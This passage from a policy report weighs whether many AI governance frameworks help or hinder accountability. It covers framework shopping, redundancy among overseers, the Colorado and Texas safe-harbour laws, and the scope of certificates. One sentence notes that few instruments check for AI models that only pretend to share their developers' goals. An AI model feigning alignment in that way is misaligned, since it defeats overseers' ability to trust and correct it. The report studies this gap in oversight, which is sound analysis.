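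A regulator could change the result with less help from customers. If it had a one in five chance of catching a company that passed off the lenient badge as the strict one, and fined the company 40, the expected fine would be 8, reducing the gain from the lenient framework from 9 to 1. But the regulator would also need to know the difference between the frameworks and have a legal basis for the fine.

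Customers who suspect that some badges are lenient but can't tell which can make things worse. Suppose they know that half are lenient, so they value every badge at 8, the average of 12 and 4. A company that follows the strict framework now loses 2, while one that follows the lenient framework gains 5. The strict companies stop following it, and customers eventually learn that every remaining badge is worth only 4. Schiff describes this danger, arguing that superficial compliance makes it harder for robust standards and serious companies to distinguish themselves.

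Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006) analyses how the sponsor of a technical standard chooses a certifier to persuade users that the standard is good. A sponsor that can choose any certifier can avoid concessions to users that it would have to make if its options were limited. This supports the view that fewer frameworks would mean better terms for the public. But Lerner and Tirole also find that regulating the choice sometimes does no good and can do harm.

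Their model also shows that a friendly certifier isn't always a bad sign. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found that sponsors with better technical standards tended to take them to friendlier bodies. One explanation is that users already wanted those standards, so the sponsors didn't need a tough body to vouch for them. This explanation assumes that users know which bodies are tough. Engineers choosing a technical standard may well know, but a patient whose scan is processed by an AI system almost certainly doesn't.

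The badge model leaves out any benefit safeguards bring to the company itself. If the strict framework prevented lawsuits that would have cost the lender 8, its net cost would be only 2, and the lender would choose it even if no customer could tell the badges apart. The case against many frameworks is therefore strongest where the harm falls on people who cannot easily sue or take their business elsewhere.

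### The argument for consolidation

If overseers cannot tell frameworks apart, an obvious remedy is to have fewer. Floridi wanted clear, shared and publicly accepted standards, and thought that the EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came closest. He discloses that he belonged to the group that wrote them. He argued that once they were published, anyone in the EU could subscribe to them, and choosing a different framework would at least be easier to notice. A customer would then need to ask a company only whether it followed the common standard and, if not, why not.

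Cihon and colleagues examined the same idea for governments. They define centralisation as putting the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues under a single global institution. They wrote about international bodies, but much of their reasoning also applies to the frameworks a company chooses between.

They argue that a central body has more power to settle conflicts. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that damaged it. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so their use made another environmental agreement's goals harder to meet, and governments took decades to amend the protocol. By contrast, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has become so influential that environmental treaty negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

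A central body would also save money, since governments and campaigners could attend one set of meetings and institutions would not each have to hire scarce AI experts. If well designed, it could discourage forum shopping, which has mostly favoured the powerful. Cihon and colleagues recall that developed countries resisted discussion of intellectual property at a UN trade body, pushed the issue towards a specialised agency and then moved it to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries.

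AI governance has not consolidated since they wrote. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a 2025 study that coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy among them. Perhaps for this reason, later writers tend to ask for less than a single authority. *Global Index on Responsible AI* accepts that countries may have legitimate reasons to differ, but objects to fragmentation when it prevents shared minimum protections for people's rights. Schiff wants standards bodies to share drafts and reuse one another's text, without requiring everyone to adopt a single standard.

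Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely, and proposes that countries recognise one another's certificates for AI systems that meet strong, trusted safety standards. Developers would also keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored each model. The proposal depends heavily on how strong the shared standards are, because if every certificate were valid everywhere and some certifiers were more lenient than others, companies would have even more reason to look for the most lenient one.

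### Why one framework might be worse

The most serious objection to consolidation is that the single framework might be weak. Suppose that governments in the badge model abolish the strict framework and keep the lenient one. Companies can no longer shop between frameworks and customers are no longer confused, but every company pays 3 for safeguards that don't protect anyone very well. The public also loses the stricter document, which critics could have used to show what the lenient one leaves out.

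A body that needs everyone's agreement tends to set weaker rules. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth and depth. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but it later left anyway. The countries that lead in AI may be among the least willing to accept strict global rules, so a central body might have to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many.

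It might also be slow to negotiate. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. By July 2026, Anthropic had already issued five versions of its safety policy that year. A company can use frequent revisions to loosen its rules, but a framework that took 11 years to arrive would describe AI systems that were no longer in use.

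Capture occurs when the organisations that a body oversees gain control of it. A single institution gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their efforts, and Cihon and colleagues point to undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They add that having many institutions is not a reliable protection, because powerful companies and governments can afford to send people to all of them and smaller groups cannot. Neither arrangement is clearly better at preventing capture, but a captured central body would probably do more damage because people would have fewer places to turn.

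Consolidation may not last. Schiff reprints a well-known cartoon in which engineers write a universal standard to replace 14 competing ones and end up with 15. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* cites research on how governments that dislike an institution's rules deliberately build new institutions to contest them. The EU's sandboxes also suggest that differences can reappear when authorities apply a common text.

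The badge model suggests a simpler remedy, which is to make existing frameworks easier to tell apart. Companies could be required to state which framework they follow, which version, and which parts they have left out. That would fairly directly address the problem of companies choosing lenient frameworks or selectively combining parts of several. It would do less about divided responsibility and might add paperwork.

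Cihon and colleagues did not recommend immediate centralisation. They thought that a well-designed central body could be beneficial but that a bad one might prove "a fate worse than fragmentation", and they suggested first watching whether existing institutions contradicted one another, coordinated their work and filled the gaps between them. The evidence since then is mixed. The OECD's definition of an AI system has been widely adopted, which is an example of coordination. But the 2025 study found that the institutions were only weakly differentiated by function, which suggests that many of them do much the same job.

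## The case that many frameworks strengthen accountability

Defenders of having many frameworks usually accept that some companies will shop among them. They think a single framework would be worse, because nobody yet knows the best way to manage AI risk, and a mistake in the only framework would expose everyone at once. The best support comes from three theories that scholars developed by studying governments: polycentric governance, redundancy and experimentalist governance. Each theory applies only under certain conditions, and AI governance meets some of those conditions better than others.

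### Many independent authorities

A polycentric system has many decision-making centres that are formally independent of one another. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where numerous cities, agencies and private suppliers provided public services. Many reformers saw this as chaos and wanted a single government for each area.

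Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, tested the reformers' view on the police. In studies of Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and other cities, she and her colleagues found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Across 80 metropolitan areas, the most efficient departments got more out of the same resources where there were many departments than where there were few. But areas were more efficient when only a few bodies ran certain technical services, such as police radio and crime laboratories.

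In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser classifies AI governance as polycentric because responsibilities overlap and nobody has ultimate authority over all of it. He is describing the system, not praising it, but its appeal is easy to see. If our lender answered to a bank examiner, a data protection authority, an ISO auditor and its corporate customers, an applicant whose complaint one of them ignored could try another.

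However, Ostrom's results depend partly on who chooses. She argued that polycentric areas did well partly because dissatisfied residents could move to another city and communities could change their contracts with outside suppliers. Residents' freedom to leave puts pressure on a police department. With voluntary AI frameworks, the company under scrutiny chooses, so a lender can reduce the pressure on itself by choosing a less strict framework. A rejected applicant can try a different lender but cannot make the first one adopt a stricter framework.

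The police studies also provide weaker evidence about overlap than they first appear to, because Ostrom and her colleagues found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. The studies support having many providers, each with its own area, more than they support having six frameworks for one company.

In 1961, Ostrom and his co-authors thought that how well independent authorities worked together depended on whether they took account of one another, made agreements, or had some central means of settling conflicts. A court can settle a dispute between two cities, but no comparable body decides what a company should do when ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD's guidance conflict.

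### Backups for fallible overseers

The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 article defending redundancy with an emergency landing he had lived through. The rudder had malfunctioned, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and attributed its reliability to that redundancy.

Administrative reformers of the time wanted government offices that never duplicated one another's work. Landau objected that such a system has no protection when one of its parts fails. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post that quotes Landau's article at length, illustrates the problem with a process of 100 steps that must all go right. If each step works 99% of the time, the whole process works only about 37% of the time. Landau proposed duplication instead, drawing on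 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that duplicating unreliable parts could produce a system more reliable than any of them. Each added part multiplies the chance of failure by a small fraction, so a few duplicates can make failure much less likely.

Suppose an auditor, a bank examiner and a journalist each look for faults in the lender's credit model, and each misses 30% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular fault is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Together they would find more than 97% of the faults, although each alone finds only 70%.

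Overlap can also reveal errors that nobody suspected. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the US Defense Department, which was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch. The post argues that nobody would have known a launch to low Earth orbit could cost under $100 million if SpaceX had not built a competing rocket. Similarly, the OECD's guidance makes it easier to notice how little the AI RMF contains on compensating victims.

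*Redundant Accountability* (2010) offers some direct evidence from nine Dutch executive agencies that had to explain the same conduct both to their parent ministries and to professional evaluators or boards of commissioners. The overlap had costs, but it made unwanted behaviour more likely to be discovered and reduced the agencies' information advantage over the ministries. It also made room for overseers with different and conflicting values. The study was small and qualitative, and the benefits may not carry over to companies that choose their own overseers, because a Dutch agency cannot replace its ministry with a more lenient one.

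#### When overseers share a blind spot

The 2.7% figure depends entirely on the assumption of independence. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how that assumption misled the aviation industry. A Boeing 747 can fly relatively safely on one of its four engines, and engineers considered it practically impossible for all four to fail on the same flight. In June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud.

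The Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because its two guidance computers had the same flaw from the beginning, not because of an outside event like the ash that hit every engine at once. The main computer produced a number too large for the system to handle, shut down and passed control to the backup. The backup was identical, so it failed in the same way.

Overseers can share flaws in the same way. Suppose that 20 of every 100 faults are of a kind that none of our three overseers looks for, such as errors that affect only recent immigrants. Each overseer still misses 30 faults, so each misses 10 of the other 80, or one in eight. The chance that all three miss a given one of those 80 is only 1 in 512, but they always miss the 20 that none of them looks for.

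| Number of overseers | Faults that everyone misses if mistakes are independent | Faults that everyone misses with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Each overseer is equally good in both columns, but when they share a blind spot, the second overseer helps somewhat and the rest are nearly useless. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) gives engineers at NASA the general rule that redundancy cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. He recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, and keeping backups from sharing power, controls or a location.

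The same advice applies to overseers. Adding a fourth overseer who shares the others' blind spot barely lowers the share of faults that everyone misses from 20%. Replacing one of the original three with someone who misses 30% of every kind of fault, including those in the blind spot, lowers it to about 6%. The replacement could be a worker, a loan applicant or a civil society group, and need not be more skilled than the others.

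#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts a fault as found if any one overseer finds it, but finding a fault doesn't oblige anyone to act. Downer points out that redundant machines need another system to recognise and respond to a failure, and that this system can fail too. If a journalist discovers that the lender unfairly refuses reliable borrowers, and neither the regulator nor the lender's customers respond, the lender faces no consequences.

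Overseers also make the opposite mistake of condemning a sound system. If each of the three does this 5% of the time, independently, a company with a sound system has a 14% chance of being wrongly condemned at least once. Requiring two overseers to agree before anyone acts would cut that figure to 0.7%. But nearly 22% of real faults would then go undetected, compared with 30% for a single overseer, so most of the gain from having three would be lost.

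Finally, a new framework adds an overseer only if somebody checks companies against it, as an accredited auditor does for ISO/IEC 42001. Guidance documents that nobody enforces would add no rows to the table, although an existing overseer might use one to ask a better question.

Doran writes in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that most academic writers think governments should remove as much overlap as possible because of its cost. Those who defend redundancy do so mainly where failure would do serious harm. Doran, writing about the US Congress, prefers to encourage redundancy when legislators are designing programmes and discourage it when the government carries them out. A similar compromise for AI would let many bodies draft and test frameworks but ask each company to follow only a few.

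### Do AI frameworks share blind spots?

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum scored 21 AI governance instruments against 29 specific risks. The instruments included laws and international declarations as well as frameworks, among them the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The scores ran from 0 to 3:

- 0: the instrument does not mention the risk.
- 1: it mentions the risk but contains nothing to act on.
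- 2: it has specific requirements or recommended practices.
- 3: it also has audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body behind them.

The 609 scores averaged 0.64. The contributor then grouped the 29 risks into eight categories, which gave 168 pairings of an instrument with a category. Of these, 58% were scored as silence, 30% as a bare mention, 10% as substantive provisions and 2% as provisions with enforcement. So in nearly nine in ten pairings, the instrument contained nothing a company could act on or an overseer could enforce.

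That doesn't by itself show a shared blind spot, because 21 specialised instruments could still cover everything between them. We wouldn't expect an instrument about cybersecurity to cover unemployment, for example. If each instrument had a 12% chance of dealing properly with any given risk, independently of the others, we would expect only about two of the 29 risks (7%) to be missed by all 21.

The contributor found eleven risks with almost no coverage anywhere, including crisis coordination between countries, the effects of AI on the stability of the whole economy, and checks for models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Eleven is well above the two that chance alone would leave uncovered. But "almost no coverage" could include risks that one instrument deals with properly, and if we count those, chance would produce nearly eight. The 12% also comes from the broad categories,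 not the 29 separate risks. The comparison is therefore suggestive at best.

The pattern of coverage is better evidence against independence. Instruments scored highest, at 1.04, on keeping AI systems aligned with their developers' intentions and under control, and lowest, at 0.30, on economic risks. The contributor attributes this to rule-writers concentrating on risks they can already address with tools such as safety tests and disclosure requirements. Responding to widespread job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together, which few bodies that write AI frameworks can arrange. If this is right, the gaps have a common cause, and another framework from the same kind of organisation would probably have the same gaps.

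Some of the scores support the case for variety. Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 on security and conflict, while the EU AI Act averaged 0.5. But nearly all the scores of 3 went to EU laws, and none went to a voluntary framework. The company wrote more detailed rules about catastrophic misuse and the legislators attached penalties, so losing either document would leave an overseer worse off.

The scoring has several weaknesses. One contributor did it alone, after choosing the instruments for their prominence, geographic variety and relevance to the most advanced AI. The scores measure what the documents contain, not what companies do, and they don't reflect how well each provision is drafted. Because scores are averaged within broad categories, an instrument with firm rules on one risk could score close to zero if it doesn't cover related risks. Other laws, such as those on banking or employment,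 may also cover some of the gaps. The contributor did publish the scores with supporting excerpts and invite people to dispute them.

### Learning by comparison

Defenders of variety also argue that different approaches produce knowledge. If every lender had to test for unfair refusals in the same way, nobody would find out whether another method worked better. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, describe a way to organise this kind of learning, which they call experimentalist governance and believe the EU had developed in fields from drug approval to electricity. It has four elements:

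1. Central and local bodies together set broad goals and ways to measure progress.
2. The local bodies pursue the goals as they see fit.
3. In return, they report regularly on their results, and their peers compare those results with what other methods achieved.
4. All of them periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures.

The EU's law on water quality shows how this works. In 2000 it replaced seven detailed directives with a general duty to bring water to "good status" by 2015, and left much of the definition of "good" to be decided as the law was carried out. National officials and experts worked out indicators in joint working groups. Each country had to submit its plans for managing water and monitoring its condition, and the European Commission published comparisons. The officials reviewed their working arrangements every two years and reorganised them when they found problems.

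An overseer usually holds an organisation to account by checking whether it followed the rules. Sabel and Zeitlin think this fails when nobody knows enough to write a good rule, so they would have the organisation justify its choices to peers who have tried something else. Suppose three lenders use different methods to avoid unfair refusals, and estimate that they wrongly refuse 3%, 4% and 6% of reliable borrowers. The third lender may have broken no rule, but it would have to explain why its rivals do better, and its customers and regulators would hear the explanation.

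Sabel and Zeitlin set only two conditions for starting such a system. Policymakers must recognise that they don't know how to achieve their goals, and no one must be powerful enough to impose a solution alone. AI governance seems to meet both. In *Experimentalist Governance* (2012), they add that the approach particularly suits international problems, where conditions vary too much for uniform rules and no sovereign can set common goals.

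Keeping the system going is harder, because participants can stall or hide bad results. Sabel and Zeitlin's answer is a "penalty default", an outcome everyone dislikes so much that they would rather cooperate. When the EU's electricity regulators and companies met to work out common rules, the Commission sometimes threatened to use its powers under competition law. Those powers were too blunt to produce good electricity rules, but the companies feared them enough to keep negotiating.

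AI frameworks mostly have the second element, the freedom to choose a method, without the third. A company that follows the AI RMF has no duty to report its results to anyone, and its peers have no common measure for comparing them. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer, but Anthropic chooses its own tests, and its rivals need not publish results from the same ones. A company also loses little by declining to join a voluntary scheme. Many frameworks give people different approaches to compare, but somebody still has to collect the results and compare them.

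The theory itself also calls for caution. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge that they describe how the EU's arrangements were meant to work, and that they lacked the evidence to fully assess whether the arrangements were effective. One of their examples, the EU's rules on assessing the environmental effects of building projects, had a reputation as one of its worst-implemented environmental laws. Regular reviews did lead to improvements. For instance, after the Commission found that developers were failing to consider alternatives, an amendment required them to disclose the main ones they had studied. But this was a binding law with compulsory reporting.

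The arguments from learning and from redundancy also conflict. Gasser describes a remarkable amount of "cross-pollination" between the people who write AI rules, through conferences, committees and informal calls. This should spread good ideas, but it should also make the frameworks more alike, and frameworks that share ideas tend to share omissions. Like Ariane 5's second computer, a framework copied from another is not much use as a backup. It would probably be best for authors to borrow methods from each other but consult different people about what could go wrong.

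### What AI policy specialists think

In April 2026 the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of discussions among policy specialists, considered the growing number of AI governance instruments. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) summarise the meeting in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, which the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published in July. Participants broadly agreed that the number of instruments was not in itself the problem. They attributed the growth to the speed of AI's development and saw some fragmentation as a natural result of working towards shared norms.

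They also worried that harmonised rules could drift towards the weakest terms everyone would accept, so they wanted individual jurisdictions to be free to demand more. Such rules would resemble the weak single framework in the badge model. One speaker distinguished real disagreement between governments from the apparent disagreement that arises when they move in the same direction at different speeds.

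The participants accepted much of the opposing case. They thought that without deliberate coordination, organisations could spend their energy reconciling overlapping requirements instead of improving what they do. Some added that this burden falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies. They also described transparency and disclosure as the foundation that makes voluntary frameworks work, and the critics want much the same thing.

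The meeting is evidence of informed opinion, not of how companies behave. Its rules kept the speakers anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether those unconcerned about the number of frameworks worked for regulators or companies. The forum had also argued against consolidation in a report the year before, so its participants' comfort with variety is unsurprising.

*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, is more resigned in tone. It describes 2025 as the year when hopes for a coherent global system gave way to incompatible rules in the EU, China, US states and dozens of other places. On this view, the important decisions will increasingly come from the banks, laboratories, city governments and hospitals that use AI.

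This is an argument for adapting to fragmentation because global agreement is not coming, but it doesn't show that fragmentation helps overseers. CFR also expects the companies that learn to navigate the different rules to shape AI's future. Critics of having many frameworks might agree, and make this their main complaint, since the companies with the most lawyers are likely to navigate the rules best.

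### Linking frameworks without merging them

If having a variety of frameworks is valuable but confusing, one remedy is to keep them separate and show how they connect. *Decoding AI Governance* proposes three tools for doing this. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, published the paper with Microsoft as an early draft for comment.

The first tool, the "stack", sorts documents by how abstract they are, with international declarations of values at the top, legislation in the middle and detailed technical standards at the bottom. Tanner and colleagues report that the stack grew from eight layers to fifteen between 2020 and 2025, so people were inventing new kinds of document as well as writing more of the old kinds.

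The "map" extends the stack into a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each topic, such as transparency or safety. A regulator who placed existing documents on this grid might find many laws on a topic but hardly any technical standards to help companies follow them, and could then commission a standard instead of another law.

"Anchors" and "hooks" describe how the documents relate. An anchor provides the foundation for other documents, and a hook builds on an anchor to cover another topic or layer. For example, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a framework under which AI developers report how they manage risk. It can be an anchor for more detailed risk management documents, and a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. A company could then write one account of its practices and use it in several places, and an overseer reading one document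 would know where to find the related ones.

The forum's participants liked the idea but warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many documents are called anchors that the label becomes meaningless. They considered the OECD's AI Principles and its definition of an AI system among the closest things to a universal anchor. They asked for the stack and map to be kept up to date, because the landscape can change within a week. One participant cautioned that only technical systems and shared vocabularies can be truly interoperable, while laws and organisations can at most be compatible. The participant added that treating a political disagreement as a technical fault could settle it without a debate.

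Linking the frameworks would help most with the test of whether outsiders know which standard applies, and less with the other tests. Some participants hoped that maps between frameworks would show companies that complying with one largely satisfies the rest, but the existing maps give little support for that.

A map can also hide the most important gaps. Partnership on AI's example takes its topics from the OECD's principles and NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A danger that appears in neither has no column, so the map would not show that it is missing. Anchors carry a similar risk, because every document that builds on a flawed anchor may inherit the flaw. Partnership on AI also accepts that people may treat different documents as anchors, which leaves a company some freedom to choose a convenient one.

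Most importantly, a link between frameworks does not oblige anyone to follow the linked guidance. Suppose the lender follows the AI RMF and wrongly refuses a borrower. At present, the borrower might never learn that the OECD has guidance on remedies. If a good map connected the AI RMF to that guidance, the borrower could find it in a few minutes and ask why the lender had not adopted it. But the lender could ignore the question unless a regulator, a court or an important customer was prepared to ask it too.

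## Whether organisations choose the most lenient framework

The case against having many frameworks depends on companies tending to pick the least demanding one. The badge model showed when companies would benefit from doing this, but even then they may choose a stricter one.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a company had engaged in framework shopping, an investigator would need to establish four things:

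1. The company could have followed a stricter framework.
2. The framework it chose demanded less on something that mattered.
3. The company chose it for that reason.
4. The company claimed more credit than the framework deserved.

The company's reason for choosing a framework is the hardest thing to establish. Suppose our lender follows the AI RMF and has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That choice alone proves very little, because a company could have many ordinary reasons for it. An email in which a manager preferred the AI RMF because nobody could fail an audit against it would be strong evidence that the lender wanted leniency. Timing might also help, for example if the lender had given up a certificate a month after an auditor found a serious fault.

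Bowen and Lölfing, in *Patchwork vs Framework*, a comparison of American and European law, list several reasons for an organisation to choose one framework over another: where it operates, its sector, the compliance systems it already has, and the AI systems it uses. They suggest that a company selling high-risk systems in Europe start from the EU AI Act, and that a bank or hospital operating only in the United States start from American law and the AI RMF. They expect most organisations to mix the two approaches to some extent. An American hospital that starts from the AI RMF hasn't evaded the EU's law if that law never applied to it. But the framework that fits a company best may also be the most lenient, and a company that chose it for both reasons will probably mention only the fit, which makes its motives hard for an investigator to establish.

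Following several frameworks at once usually adds work, so it is nearly the opposite of choosing the most lenient one, unless the company keeps only the easy parts of each. In *A blueprint has to choose*, Saxton (2026) describes how a consultant might first settle the legal question of whether the EU AI Act applies, then use NIST's four functions within the client's existing risk process and ISO/IEC 42001 as the reference for the management system. The consultant records whether to adopt, adapt or not adopt each candidate standard, why, and what adopting it would require of the organisation. Saxton remarks that organisations rarely write down that last part. If they did, an investigator could check whether a company consistently rejected the most demanding standards.

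### Colorado's test for an acceptable framework

A law that protects companies for following a framework gives them another reason to look for an easy one, so it matters which frameworks the law accepts. Colorado had the most carefully worded test for this. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, covered AI systems that helped make important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan, a job or a home.

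The Act relied on frameworks in two places. First, a company using such a system needed a risk management programme that was "reasonable" in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, and of the company's size, its systems and its data. Second, the Act contained a safe harbour, a rule that protects an organisation from liability if it followed a recognised framework. A company that the attorney general took to court had a defence if it had discovered and fixed the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to comply in other respects with one of the following:

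- the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001
- another nationally or internationally recognised framework, if its standards were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than the requirements of this part 17", meaning the Act itself
- a framework that the attorney general had designated.

The statute's first option joins the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", so a company relying on it had to comply with both and could not simply pick the milder one. Bowen and Lölfing instead summarise the defence as requiring alignment with recognised frameworks such as the AI RMF "or" ISO/IEC 42001.

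The second option would probably have excluded most weak frameworks. For example, a lending association's framework with no provision for bias testing would have failed, even if every bank in the country had heard of it, because the Act required companies to assess each system for discrimination at least once a year. Companies also had to give people the main reasons for a decision against them and usually a chance to appeal. Few voluntary frameworks include all these requirements, so a strict reading might have excluded nearly all of them.

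However, the two named frameworks did not have to pass the same test. The AI RMF requires neither yearly assessments nor notices to rejected applicants, so it might well have failed that test. It also sets no threshold for compliance, and it is unclear how a company would have proved it was "in compliance". The company bore the burden of proof, which at least meant that the attorney general could challenge a vague claim.

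The reference to the "latest version" was another weakness, because NIST could have changed what the defence required without any vote in Colorado. The White House had told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, so a revision could have weakened the guidance on discrimination, which was the subject of the Act.

The Act had a more concrete test for banks. It treated a bank as fully compliant if a regulator examined it under AI rules that were substantially equivalent to the Act or stricter. At a minimum, those rules had to require regular audits for compliance with anti-discrimination law, and action to reduce any discrimination. It would probably be easier to establish whether a set of rules requires audits than whether it is "substantially equivalent" to the Act.

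#### Whether anyone used the defence

It is very unlikely that any company used Colorado's defence in court. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, whose duties were due to begin on 30 June 2026 after a delay. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the AI developer x.AI sued to block the Act and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. A federal court then ordered him not to pursue any violation that occurred up to two weeks after it ruled on x.AI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, before those duties took effect.

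The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and contains no framework defence. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the American privacy group EPIC, says the legislature also removed the duty of care to avoid discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Companies will instead have to disclose that they use AI in important decisions and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person affected can also ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

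Companies in Colorado therefore can't choose a framework to gain this defence, but this is mainly because the legislature removed most of the duties that the defence concerned. Rejected borrowers will more easily learn that an AI system was involved, but the attorney general will find it harder to ask whether the lender had looked for discrimination before using it.

### The looser test in Texas

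The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code that took effect on 1 January 2026, contains a comparable safe harbour. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through means such as feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI.

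| | Colorado's 2024 Act (replaced) | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks named | The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 together | NIST's generative AI profile |
| Test for other frameworks | Recognised, and substantially equivalent to the Act or stricter | Recognised |
| How closely the company must follow the framework | Compliance | Substantial compliance |
| Must the company have fixed the violation? | Yes | Not under this provision |
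| Does the defence work without a framework? | No | Yes, if the company discovered the violation through feedback, testing or state guidelines |

"Recognised" describes how well known a framework is, not how strict it is. A framework that only required a lender to appoint an AI officer and hold an annual meeting might qualify if it were well known enough. A Texas court might refuse to accept such a weak framework, but the statute gives it no explicit reason to.

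The named profile also suits our lender poorly, because NIST wrote it for generative AI and a model that scores loan applicants doesn't generate anything in the usual sense. The lender would probably rely on "another" framework, the option for which the provision sets its weakest test.

Even so, Texas probably gives companies little reason to look for a lenient framework, because they can get the same protection without one. If the lender's own testers discover the violation, the lender escapes liability whether it follows ISO/IEC 42001, a one-page pledge or nothing. The law's prohibitions are also narrow. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. If the lender's model wrongly refused recent immigrants more often but the lender had not intended this, there would probably be no violation. The law also treats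 a federally insured bank as complying with this prohibition if it obeys banking law.

A Texas case about the defence could show which frameworks companies cite when money is at stake and which ones a judge accepts. But the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the problem and documents the fix in that time. Most companies that could win by citing a framework could more easily avoid the lawsuit by fixing the problem.

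### Choosing what a certificate covers

A company that seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has chosen one of the more demanding options, because an outside auditor will check its work. But the company still decides which of its activities the auditor looks at. The certificate includes a scope statement describing the activities, products or services it covers.

Suppose our lender has ten AI systems. It could obtain a certificate for the chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, leave out the model it uses to decide who gets a loan, and put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its home page. Most rejected applicants would assume that the certificate covered the loan model. The lender would have found a lenient option within a single framework, so fewer frameworks would not solve this problem.

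There can also be good reasons for a narrow scope. A company may want to learn from certifying one product before it tries the rest, or its customers may care about only one. Red Hat, a software company, announced its certification for a single product, OpenShift AI, which could be enough for buyers of that product. The *ISO 42001 FAQs* from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, direct customers to the certificate for a list of the services it covers. Customers have to check that list before relying on the certificate for a particular service.

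Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and sends users of its consumer plans to another article. The certificate may still cover the consumer products, because one management system can cover a whole company. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry body's public register, confirms the certification and describes the standard's purpose, but doesn't give the certificate's scope. A customer would need the certificate itself to learn the scope, and Anthropic makes it available through its Trust Center.

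Anthropic's announcement of the certificate could also lead customers to assume that the auditor checked the company's safety policy, because Anthropic describes the certification as building on its existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stating the certificate's scope in the same paragraph could have made clear whether the auditor checked that policy.

#### A clearer way to publish the scope

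OpenAI publishes the scope of its audits more clearly, though for different standards. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) is a table showing which products are in scope for each of several security and privacy audits. Six of the eight enterprise products are in scope for all three programmes listed, and the other two are in scope for two of them. A customer can check this without opening a certificate.

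ISO/IEC 42001 does not appear in that table or on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, which lists four ISO certifications for security and privacy. A critic might call this framework shopping, since a standard for information security requires much less attention to public harm than one for managing AI.

The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI chose its standards because they were lenient. It could presumably have sought a certificate for AI management, and the standards it lists demand less on that subject. But we don't know why it chose them, and its business customers may ask about data security first. OpenAI also describes the audited measures as security and privacy controls, so in these documents it isn't claiming credit for managing AI risk in general. The accusation would be much stronger if it cited the same certificates as proof that its models were safe.

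### Choosing the certifier

A company also hires its own certifier, which could lose the client by being too strict. Two checks limit the damage.

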